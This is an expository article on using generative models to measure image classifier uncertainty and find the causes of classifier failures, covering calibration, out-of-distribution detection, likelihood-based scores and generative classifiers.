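# Using generative models to measure classifier uncertainty and find the causes of classifier failures

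## Classifier uncertainty, classifier failure and generative models

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with millions of parameters tuned on labelled examples. Researchers usually measure a classifier's quality by its test accuracy, the share of unseen images that it labels correctly. Because accuracy is an average, it does not show whether the classifier is likely to be wrong about a particular X-ray or road scene, or which kinds of image it repeatedly mislabels.

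A generative model learns from a collection of data how to produce similar data, and some generative models also assign a probability to any input. Researchers use generative models to estimate how far to trust a classifier's prediction and to look for properties that the classifier's failures share. The classifier under study is the target classifier, and a generative model that produces inputs for it is a generator.

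### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a neural classifier with K classes outputs K real numbers, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that largest value, here 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It is the simplest confidence score. Shannon entropy uses the whole list of probabilities instead:

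$$H(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y=k\mid x)\,\log p(y=k\mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes are equally probable. In the example, the entropy is 0.83 and the maximum is 1.10.

A confidence of 0.67 is only worth taking literally if the classifier is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. To measure the departure from this ideal, researchers sort n test predictions into M bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the average confidence there. The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE):

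$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A bin that holds a fifth of the predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, adds 0.02 to the total. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists most binned measures as biased.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older 5-layer network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. For example, dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by two lowers the MSP from 0.67 to 0.51 without changing the predicted class.

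The overconfidence finding does not hold for all neural networks. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several newer families, including the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that as images become more corrupted, the calibration error of current models falls even though their accuracy also falls. One would expect this pattern from models that were underconfident on uncorrupted images.

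Often a user only needs to rank predictions by confidence, to decide which ones a person should check first. The standard measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Squaring every score would ruin a classifier's calibration but not change its AUROC, because the scores would stay in the same order.

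*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used MSP as such a score. MSP separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 97% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 93% on the ten-class photographs of CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The digits that the MNIST classifier got wrong had an average MSP of 86%, which is far too high as a probability of being right, but their scores were still usually lower than those of correct predictions. AUROC also ignores how rare errors are, and the MNIST classifier erred on only 1.7% of test images. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on rarity, and on that measure MSP scored 48% at picking out the errors.

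### A confident prediction on an unfamiliar input

A small example shows what a class probability leaves out. Let each input be a single number x. Inputs of class 1 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, inputs of class 2 follow one with mean 1 and variance 1, and the classes are equally common. Bayes' rule divides the density of class 2 by the sum of both densities, and nearly everything cancels:

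$$p(\text{class 2}\mid x)=\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}+e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

A softmax with logits −x and x computes exactly this function. No classifier that has only x to go on can do better, and on inputs from the two classes this one is perfectly calibrated. (It is still wrong about 16% of the time, because the classes overlap.)

At x = 0 the probability of class 2 is 0.5, and at x = 1 it is about 0.88. At x = 10 it differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. But the density of class 2 at x = 10 is only about $10^{-18}$, so class 2 would almost never produce such an input. The probability is high because the density of class 1 is nearly 500 million times smaller, and the formula depends only on the ratio of the two densities. A class probability therefore does not indicate whether the input is familiar. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution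 (OOD), and x = 10 is an extreme case.

The overall density p(x) has the opposite weakness to the classifier's confidence, so low values of the two indicate different risks. The density is tiny at x = 10, as one would want, but it is highest at x = 0, where the classifier can do no better than chance.

Something similar to the x = 10 case happens in real networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) is about networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of finitely many regions. If we multiply an input by larger and larger factors, it ends up in a region that stretches to infinity, where the gaps between logits keep growing. Hein et al. prove that, under a mild condition, the confidence then tends to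 1 in almost every direction. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, since it only divides the gaps by a constant. Hein et al. also point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a limited range.

The evidence against MSP is weaker for images. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their MNIST classifier pure random noise, the average MSP was 91%, higher than the average on digits it misclassified. MSP still separated test digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects results from many papers and finds that the AUROC of softmax confidence for OOD detection does not fall below about 78%. Three of those papers report AUROCs between 89.9% and 91.8% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. MSP is therefore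 a usable OOD score on many image benchmarks, but its definition does not guarantee that it will work on others.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

At x = 0 the classes overlap, so a million more labelled examples would leave the probability at 0.5. This uncertainty comes from the data and is called aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare it to the toss of a coin. They stress that it is irreducible only for a given description of the input, because measuring a second property of each object may separate classes that overlapped.

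Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or from the choice of model. In the example, it arises when the two distributions have to be estimated from samples. Suppose that the standard deviation of class 1 is really 1.25 and not 1, a difference that is easy to miss with twenty samples. Correcting it changes the probability of class 2 from 0.50 to 0.51 at x = 0, from 0.88 to 0.82 at x = 1, and from almost 1 to 0.17 at x = 10. A modest error in the model therefore does little harm near the data but reverses the answer far from it, and the MSP computed from the mistaken model does not reveal this.

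A single probability cannot separate the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a person who knows a coin is fair and a person who knows nothing about its bias will both give heads a probability of one half. The usual way round this is to keep several plausible models, for instance networks trained from different random starts, and to split the entropy of their average prediction:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\bigl(p(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr)+I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

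Here θ is a model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over models. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which researchers usually read as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much the models disagree, and they usually read it as epistemic uncertainty. If four networks all give class 2 a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If two give it 0 and two give it 1, the average is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is all epistemic.

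The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less reliable than it looks. *Position* (2025), a critique of the dichotomy, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, which make contradictory predictions with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by disagreement between models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidate models remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the mutual-information term is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that it can be very inaccurate.

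Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample in which all training inputs come from one place, where the labels are coin flips. At a second place, the label equals a hidden bit, about which the training data contain no information. Collecting more training examples leaves the label at the second place completely uncertain, but a single observation there settles it. Young concludes that whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. The construction is artificial, but OOD inputs are ordinarily in the same position as the second place, because more of the same training data may never come near them.

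Young also proves that disagreement between networks can shrink to zero while the epistemic term does not change. The proof concerns an idealised form of training, so it does not show that every ensemble fails, but it is a reason to seek other evidence that an input is unfamiliar, such as from a model of the inputs. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) gives usable definitions for such work. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the observations for a fixed set of input features, and epistemic uncertainty stems from the choice of model and the amount of data.

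### Single errors and systematic failures

Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabels, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88% confidence. These isolated errors don't show whether the classifier would also fail on similar photographs.

A systematic failure is an error rate that is clearly higher on inputs sharing some attribute than on comparable inputs without it. The attribute might be blur, an unusual background or a particular camera angle, and the inputs that share it are called a slice. The inputs must be comparable because, if blurred images also show harder classes, their higher error rate may have nothing to do with blur.

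A well-calibrated classifier can still fail often on one kind of image without being less confident about it. If a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 900 are correct, its ECE is zero. If 100 of those images were taken at night and the classifier got 50 of them wrong, its error rate is 50% at night and under 6% otherwise, even though its confidence is 0.9 in both cases. *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) treats uncertainty as a measure of potential failure and aims to describe the uncertain inputs. This is reasonable when confidence drops with accuracy, but it would miss the night images.

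### What the main generative models learn

A softmax classifier models the probability of a class given an input. Generative models describe the distribution of the inputs, either across all images or within a given class.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder q maps an image x to a distribution over short vectors z, called codes, and the decoder maps a code back to a distribution over images. The space of codes is the latent space. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of each training image:

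$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\log p(x\mid z)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The KL term, which measures the difference between two distributions, keeps the codes close to a simple distribution p(z), usually a standard normal, so that a new sample from p(z) decodes into a plausible image. The images are often blurry, and Oberdiek and colleagues preferred a plain autoencoder for their system because its reconstructions looked better.

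A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random code into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator to make them worse. Le Coz and colleagues note that this process is unstable, because the generator has difficulty improving if the discriminator becomes too much better than the generator. The discriminator is discarded after training. In a well-trained GAN, a small step in the latent space (the space of codes) makes a small, meaningful change in the image, so moving from one code to another can gradually turn an 8 into a 3. In StyleGAN2, a GAN known for its realistic faces, different directions in the latent space largely control different attributes, such as pose or hairstyle.

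Autoregressive models and flows are built so that one can compute the probability of an image exactly. An autoregressive model puts the pixels in some order and learns to predict each from those before it; the product of the predictions is the probability of the whole image. A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that maps images to codes of the same size with a simple distribution. The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables rule, in which the determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x:

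$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

A diffusion model is trained on images mixed with random noise in varying proportions, and it learns to predict the noise in each mixture. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Many diffusion models also take a text description as input, so the user can control the result through the text as well as the starting noise.

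All these models can generate new data, but they differ in how much computation this takes, whether they provide a likelihood (the probability or density the model assigns to an input), and how they can be used for search.

| Model | How one draws a sample | Likelihood | Latent space to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | One pass through the decoder | Lower bound | Compact; the encoder supplies codes for real images |
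| GAN | One pass through the generator | None | Compact; a real image needs a separate search for its code |
| Autoregressive model | One pixel or image patch at a time | Exact | None in the basic form |
| Flow | Usually one pass through the inverse function | Exact | As large as the image; every image has an exact code |
| Diffusion model | Repeated denoising steps | Lower bound or numerical estimate | Starting noise, usually much larger than a GAN code; often a text prompt as well |

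A likelihood seems to provide what the classifier lacks at x = 10, but a low likelihood may not reliably mark an unfamiliar image. Researchers can use a latent space or a prompt to produce failures that are too rare to appear in a test set. An attribute that these failures share may not be what causes them. To find out whether it is, researchers have to change the attribute and hold the rest of the image fixed. Research on generative models and classifier errors therefore addresses two questions: how uncertain the target classifier is on a given input, and what the inputs it gets wrong have in common.

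## Likelihood under a generative model as a measure of uncertainty

A classifier's confidence depends only on how its classes compare with one another, so researchers use generative models to measure how familiar an input is. The obvious measure is the likelihood of the image, p(x). Another is the likelihood of the classifier's features, the vector f(x) that the last layer converts into logits. A model that has learned a separate distribution p(x|y) for each class can also produce its own class probabilities through Bayes' rule.

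### Unfamiliar images with a high likelihood

The simplest rule is to fit a density model to the training images and reject any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) tested this rule with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC here is the probability that a random CIFAR-100 image has a higher likelihood than a random image from another source. It was 100% against pure noise and 82% against Tiny ImageNet (small photographs), but only 20% against SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.7% against Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothes). PixelCNN therefore gave the clothing picture a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-100 photograph in more than 99% of pairs.

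Shao and colleagues had reason to expect this, because Nalisnick and colleagues had reported in 2018 that leading generative models can assign higher likelihoods to images completely unlike their training data. Reversing the rule to reject high likelihoods does not help, because the detector would catch nearly all the clothes but accept pure noise.

Part of the explanation is probably that simple images are easy to predict. An autoregressive model multiplies the probabilities of all the pixel values, and in a flat black background each value is nearly certain once the model has processed its neighbours. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a model gives each value a probability of 0.5 in a smooth image and 0.1 in a detailed photograph. The log-likelihoods are then −2,129 and −7,074 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the smooth image's is almost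 5,000 nats higher. This can happen even if every training image was a detailed photograph, because the model can learn from skies and walls in those photographs that flat regions continue.

### Density and typicality

One might blame the model for this and hope for a better one, but a perfect model can behave in the same way. Take a standard Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions, for which we know the density exactly:

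$$\log p(x)=-\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi-\frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The density is highest at the centre, where the second term is zero. For a random sample, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normal numbers, with a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 78. The log-density of a sample is therefore on average 1,536 nats below that of the centre, with a standard deviation of about 39. Yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 55 from the centre, and the probability that one falls within half that distance is below $10^{-400}$.

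Few samples land near the centre, where the density is highest, because the region around it has so little volume. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and in 3,072 dimensions the volume grows so fast with distance from the centre that it outweighs the falling density out to the shell where nearly all samples land. Researchers call this shell the typical set. If x were an image with every pixel value standardised, the centre would be the average training image, a featureless blur. It would pass any threshold on p(x), although samples from the model would almost never look like it.

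This suggests a two-sided test, which rejects an input if its log-likelihood is too far above or below the usual value on training data. The test would reject the centre of the Gaussian, whose log-likelihood is 39 standard deviations above the usual value. It would also reject most Fashion-MNIST images, since their likelihoods barely overlap with those of CIFAR-100. SVHN images would be harder to detect, because an AUROC of 20% leaves considerable overlap.

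An unusual input can also pass the two-sided test, because the result depends on a total over all coordinates rather than on each coordinate. For example, take the vector whose first coordinate is √3,072 ≈ 55.4 and whose other coordinates are all zero. Its log-density is exactly average, but its first coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the mean, and no one will ever draw such a sample.

Density also depends on the coordinates. If we replace a standard normal number by its percentile, we lose no information, but the new variable is uniform and its density is the same everywhere. A threshold on density that rejected extreme values before the change now rejects nothing. For continuous data, then, "low density" is partly a statement about how someone chose to measure the input. (PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, so it escapes this particular problem.)

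Even a reliable measure of familiarity would not show which familiar images a classifier gets wrong. Shao and colleagues point out that a model of the images contains no information about the classifier. p(x) would be the same for two classifiers trained on the same data, even if they made quite different mistakes. They model the features instead, both for this reason and because images are complex and have far more dimensions than features, which makes the distribution of images harder to model.

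### The likelihood of the classifier's features

Their method starts from an ordinary trained classifier, which they leave unchanged. They run the training images through it, collect the feature vectors, and fit a Gaussian mixture to them:

$$p(f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(f;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each of the K components has a weight $\pi_k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which Shao and colleagues restrict to be diagonal. K is 100 or 1,000 in the main experiments. Expectation-maximisation fits the mixture without class labels, alternating between estimating which component each vector came from and updating the components. At test time, the method rejects an image if $p(f(x))$ is below a threshold T, which they choose on validation images to balance missed errors against false alarms. Researchers also use such mixtures to group errors, but this method uses only the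 total density.

The target classifiers were two convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, a DenseNet with a test accuracy of 72.8% and a Wide ResNet with 80.2%. The first test concerned ordinary mistakes on test images. A Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all images by likelihood and checks whether correctly and incorrectly classified ones are evenly mixed, gave $p=1.9\times10^{-13}$ for the feature mixture and $p=8.58\times10^{-5}$ for PixelCNN. Shao and colleagues take the feature mixture's result as proof that it separates right from wrong predictions, and they call the PixelCNN distributions "almost indistinguishable".

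By the usual standards, however, both p-values are tiny. Even a p-value of $10^{-13}$ is compatible with a nearly useless score, because a p-value depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the difference. The AUROC measures only the size, and equals the Mann–Whitney statistic divided by the number of correct–incorrect pairs. If the test used all 10,000 test images, including the Wide ResNet's roughly 2,000 errors, the p-values would correspond to AUROCs of only about 55% and 53%. With fewer images, the same p-values would correspond to higher AUROCs.

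ROC curves give a better idea of how useful the mixture is. It outperformed PixelCNN, as well as a VAE and a masked autoregressive flow (a type of normalizing flow) that Shao and colleagues fitted to the same features, though the VAE and flow were small networks and larger ones might have done better. A stronger baseline was temperature-scaled confidence, which is computed after dividing the logits by a single well-chosen number. The mixture roughly matched it on the Wide ResNet and did worse on the DenseNet, so modeling the density of the features had no advantage over temperature scaling for catching ordinary test errors.

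Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the features. They moved each test image's feature vector by gradient descent towards higher likelihood, with a penalty for moving far, and then applied the last layer again. If low likelihood caused the classifier's failures, this should have corrected many of them. The procedure corrected some mistakes but introduced others, so the DenseNet's test accuracy rose from 72.7% to at most 73.4%, and the Wide ResNet's hardly changed.

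### One Gaussian for each class

A mixture fitted without labels ignores something the classifier's designers usually know, namely which class each training image belongs to. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to fit a Gaussian to each class's features and to score a test image by its distance from the nearest class. The usual version gives all classes one shared covariance matrix Σ and measures the Mahalanobis distance, which counts each direction in units of its normal spread:

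$$M(x)=\min_{c}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

When we expand the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features $f$ to a class mean, the term $f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f$ is the same for every class. It therefore cancels when Bayes' rule compares the classes, leaving terms that are linear in the features, like the logits of an ordinary last layer. Unlike the softmax, the Mahalanobis score keeps the quadratic term, which grows fastest as an input moves away from the data.

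In the one-dimensional example with class means at −1 and 1, the squared distance is 81 at x = 10 and an ordinary 1 at x = 0. Like p(x), the distance therefore detects unfamiliar inputs but not class overlap, which the softmax entropy measures.

Deep deterministic uncertainty, a method from 2021, fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to the features of each class. It uses the resulting feature density to measure epistemic uncertainty and the softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. A classifier can discard information it does not need to distinguish its classes, and if it maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, no density model of the features can tell them apart. The method therefore restricts training so that the network cannot stretch or squeeze distances between images too much. Estimating a separate covariance for each class requires plenty of data.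 CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and the Wide ResNet has 640 features, so a full covariance matrix estimated from one class alone has no inverse.

Shao and colleagues compared their mixture with the Mahalanobis score and temperature-scaled confidence on unfamiliar images. The familiar data are CIFAR-100, and the AUROCs are averages over five runs:

| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet: mixture | DenseNet: Mahalanobis | DenseNet: confidence | Wide ResNet: mixture | Wide ResNet: Mahalanobis | Wide ResNet: confidence |
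|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.7% | 94.4% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.8% | 95.3% | 74.0% | 85.0% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 94.5% | 85.9% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 70.0% | 100% | 100% | 88.3% |

On the DenseNet, both feature scores are far better than confidence. On the more accurate Wide ResNet, the mixture beats confidence by only one to three points on the three sets of real images, and its standard deviation over the five runs is about two to four points. The Mahalanobis score is worse than confidence on all three. The methods differ clearly on the Wide ResNet only for pure noise, which few applications need to detect.

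The case for doing without labels is stronger when labels are scarce. In a third experiment, the Wide ResNet was trained on only 100 labelled images per class and reached about 64.5% accuracy. Against SVHN, the mixture scored 72%, confidence 62% and the Mahalanobis score 49%, about chance. But the Mahalanobis score did slightly better than the mixture on Tiny ImageNet, as did confidence on Fashion-MNIST.

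The mixture also detected adversarial examples, which are images with imperceptible changes that make the classifier fail, with AUROCs between 76% and 100% depending on the attack and the network. Confidence did not detect them reliably. However, the attacks followed the gradient of the classifier's loss, so these results are weak evidence of how well the mixture would detect attacks that also try to keep the feature likelihood high.

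These results come from small images and networks from 2016. Minderer and colleagues found that several newer model families are both more accurate and better calibrated, so the gains on the DenseNet are a poor guide to how much feature density would help a current classifier. Changing the classifier itself, for instance by training it on generated outliers, can also improve OOD detection.

### Class probabilities from class-conditional likelihoods

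A generative classifier does not need a separately trained softmax network at all. It learns how images of each class are distributed and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{k}p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}$$

Here p(y) is the frequency of class y, which researchers usually assume is equal for all classes. The denominator is p(x), so the model provides a measure of how familiar the input is as well as the class probabilities. But dividing by p(x) removes that measure from the probabilities, as it did at x = 10 in the one-dimensional example. Detecting an unusual input therefore requires looking at the likelihoods before the division, and on images these have the same problems as p(x).

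A generative classifier makes its own errors, and its class probabilities measure its own uncertainty rather than the target classifier's. They can serve as a second opinion on the target classifier's prediction, but a disagreement does not show which classifier is wrong.

In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) wanted a classifier that would abstain on inputs that belong to none of its classes. They first showed how an ordinary network fails at this by training one on MNIST digits and testing it on a mixture of digits and 31,460 handwritten characters from the 50 alphabets of Omniglot, after removing characters that looked like digits. Every prediction on an Omniglot character counted as an error. The network gave 5,644 images a confidence of 1, up to numerical precision, and 343 of these were Omniglot characters, so no confidence threshold could reduce the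 error rate below 6.1%.

This is a failure for anyone who needs near-certainty, but confidence still has some value. Only about 1% of the Omniglot characters reached the maximum confidence, compared with about half of the digits.

The replacement that Wang and colleagues propose trains a separate generator $G_k$, either a GAN or a VAE decoder, on the images of each class k. To classify a test image x, it searches each generator's latent space for the code whose output is most similar to x:

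$$z_k^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\;s\bigl(x,G_k(z)\bigr)$$

The similarity s is the negative Euclidean distance between pixel values. The search starts from the best of many random codes, or from the VAE encoder's estimate, and improves that code by numerical optimisation. The class with the closest match is the prediction, and the similarity of that match is the confidence. A user can look at the matching image to see why the classifier chose that class.

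This method doesn't use a likelihood, so the generator can be a GAN. The confidence is based on an absolute distance instead of a ratio between classes, so it can be low for every class at once. Wang and colleagues argue that a generator trained on road signs would never produce an elephant. That is plausible for elephants, but pixel distance is biased. For example, a nearly blank image can be closer to a thin generated 1 than an elaborate 8 is to its best match. The search can also get stuck at a poor latent code, and the distance then reflects the optimiser's failure rather than how well the generator can match the image.

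### From one generator per class to diffusion models

Modern generative classifiers use a single large model that takes the class as an input. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, built one from Imagen and Stable Diffusion, two models that generate images from text. They add noise to the test image and let the model remove it, once for each class, with a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The correct prompt should help the model most, so the predicted class is the one with the smallest average error:

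$$\hat y=\arg\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Bigl[w_t\,\bigl\lVert x-\hat x_\theta(x_t,y_k,t)\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at noise level t, ε is the random noise, $\hat x_\theta$ is the model's reconstruction, and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. With suitable weights, this error corresponds to a lower bound on log p(x|y). But Clark and Jaini chose their weights because they gave good accuracy on CIFAR-100. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, Imagen reached 68.9% accuracy with such hand-made weights and 62.0% with weights derived from the bound. The diffusion classifier thus compares scores that are related to likelihood but adjusted to produce correct rankings.

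The method takes a lot of computation because the average needs many noise samples for every class. Clark and Jaini reduced the computation by up to a factor of a thousand with two changes. They use the same noisy image for all classes, so that scores differ only because of the prompts. After at least 20 evaluations per class, they also drop every class that a paired t-test shows to be clearly worse than the best one. Each image still needs tens of evaluations per class on average.

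Autoregressive models can compute a likelihood without repeated sampling. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which represents an image as a series of grids of discrete tokens, from coarse to fine, and predicts each grid from the coarser ones. The model computes the image's likelihood under each class in one pass. An improved version, A-VARC+, first scores all classes on the coarse grids alone, then computes the full likelihood only for the best ten. This saves computation because the first five grids contain only 55 of the 680 tokens.

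Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and computation per image on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. One GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations.

| Classifier | Accuracy | GFLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ordinary classifier) | 91.9% | 4.1 |
| Normalizing flow | 51.1% | 9.2 |
| Diffusion, 25 samples per class | 86.3% | 286,288 |
| Diffusion, with extra samples for the top five classes | 90.3% | 415,056 |
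| VAR, basic version | 83.3% | 14,105 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.3% | 4,649 |

The 25-sample diffusion classifier uses about 2,900 GFLOPs per class, and the basic VAR classifier about 140. Without early elimination, the total computation for each would grow tenfold with 1,000 classes. A-VARC+ needs 89 times less computation than the better diffusion classifier, but it is less accurate than ResNet-50 despite needing over a thousand times as much computation. The flow needs almost as little computation as ResNet-50 because it represents the classes as Gaussians in its code space and only compares distances there, but it misclassifies almost half the images.

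### How a small modelling error becomes overconfidence

An image likelihood is a sum over thousands of dimensions, and so are its errors. With two equally common classes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)}=\log p(x\mid y_1)-\log p(x\mid y_2)$$

Suppose that an image is equally likely under both classes, so the correct odds are 1 to 1, but the model overestimates the log-likelihood under $y_1$ by 0.01 nats per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions the error adds up to 30.7 nats, and the odds become $e^{30.7}$, or about $2\times10^{13}$ to 1. The classifier then assigns $y_1$ a probability of almost 1, when the correct probability is 0.5. The model is still an excellent density model, and nobody would notice an error this small by looking at its samples.

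The size of the problem depends on how the errors combine. An error that is the same for both classes cancels in the subtraction. If the errors are independent and their signs are random, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions, to about 0.55 nats, which gives harmless odds of 1.7 to 1. Errors that consistently favour one class are dangerous, and they arise easily. For example, a model that treats neighbouring pixels as independent when they carry the same information counts the same evidence many times.

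Chen and colleagues observed something like this instability when they added a little noise to the internal representation from which their system computes the tokens. The decoded image looked almost the same, but 69% of the tokens changed, and so did the likelihood. Combining the likelihoods of ten noisy copies raised the basic classifier's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%, so the fluctuations had been large enough to change the predicted class for at least one image in twenty. Fluctuations of that size can also change a class's probability from 0.6 to 0.99 without affecting accuracy.

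Diffusion classifiers also introduce error by computing a bound on the log-likelihood instead of the log-likelihood itself. If the gap between the two is 3 nats larger for one class than for another, the computed odds between those classes are wrong by a factor of about 20.

### Accuracy under distribution shift

Much of the recent interest in generative classifiers comes from their accuracy on data that differ from the training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) studied spurious correlations, which are links between an attribute and a label that hold in the training data but do not define the class. For example, few of the blond people in the face dataset CelebA are men, so a classifier for hair colour may learn to rely on gender. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once such a shortcut explains most of the labels, but a generative classifier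 also learns the hair because it has to model the whole image.

On five benchmarks, these generative classifiers had the highest accuracy under distribution shift. Their accuracy on the worst group in CelebA was 69.4%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training, although simply balancing the classes reached 68.9%. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, their accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, they had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods, but their accuracy on data like the training data was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training.

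A classifier does not seem to gain this advantage just by being generative. Li and colleagues also compared two linear methods on artificial data: logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that models each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance. Linear discriminant analysis did better when the class-defining feature was reliable, but fell behind on both familiar and shifted data when they increased that feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6. On drawings of ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues found that the better diffusion classifier reached 53.7% accuracy, ResNet-50 45.5% and A-VARC+ 34.0%. They suspect that the diffusion classifier's robustness comes from training on noisy images.

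These accuracies don't measure how reliable the probabilities are. Accuracy depends only on which class has the largest likelihood, while confidence also depends on how much larger that likelihood is than the others. Multiplying all of a classifier's log-likelihoods by 100 would leave its accuracy unchanged but push almost every probability close to 0 or 1.

### Measured calibration

Measurements of calibration are much rarer than measurements of accuracy. Clark and Jaini report one for Imagen on CIFAR-100. They applied a softmax to the average denoising errors, with a temperature chosen on held-out images, and found the result poorly calibrated, which they attribute to noise in the estimates. A less obvious quantity did better. They took n(x), the total number of model evaluations before the t-test had eliminated all classes but one, and converted it into a confidence:

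$$p(\hat y\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,n(x)/\tau-\beta}}$$

The constants τ and β again come from a small labelled set. A hard image needs more evaluations to settle, so its confidence is lower. These confidences were fairly well calibrated, but they no longer have much to do with Bayes' rule. The useful signal was how long the competition between the classes lasted, and converting this into a probability required labelled examples. Whether the conversion would hold for images unlike CIFAR-100 is an open question.

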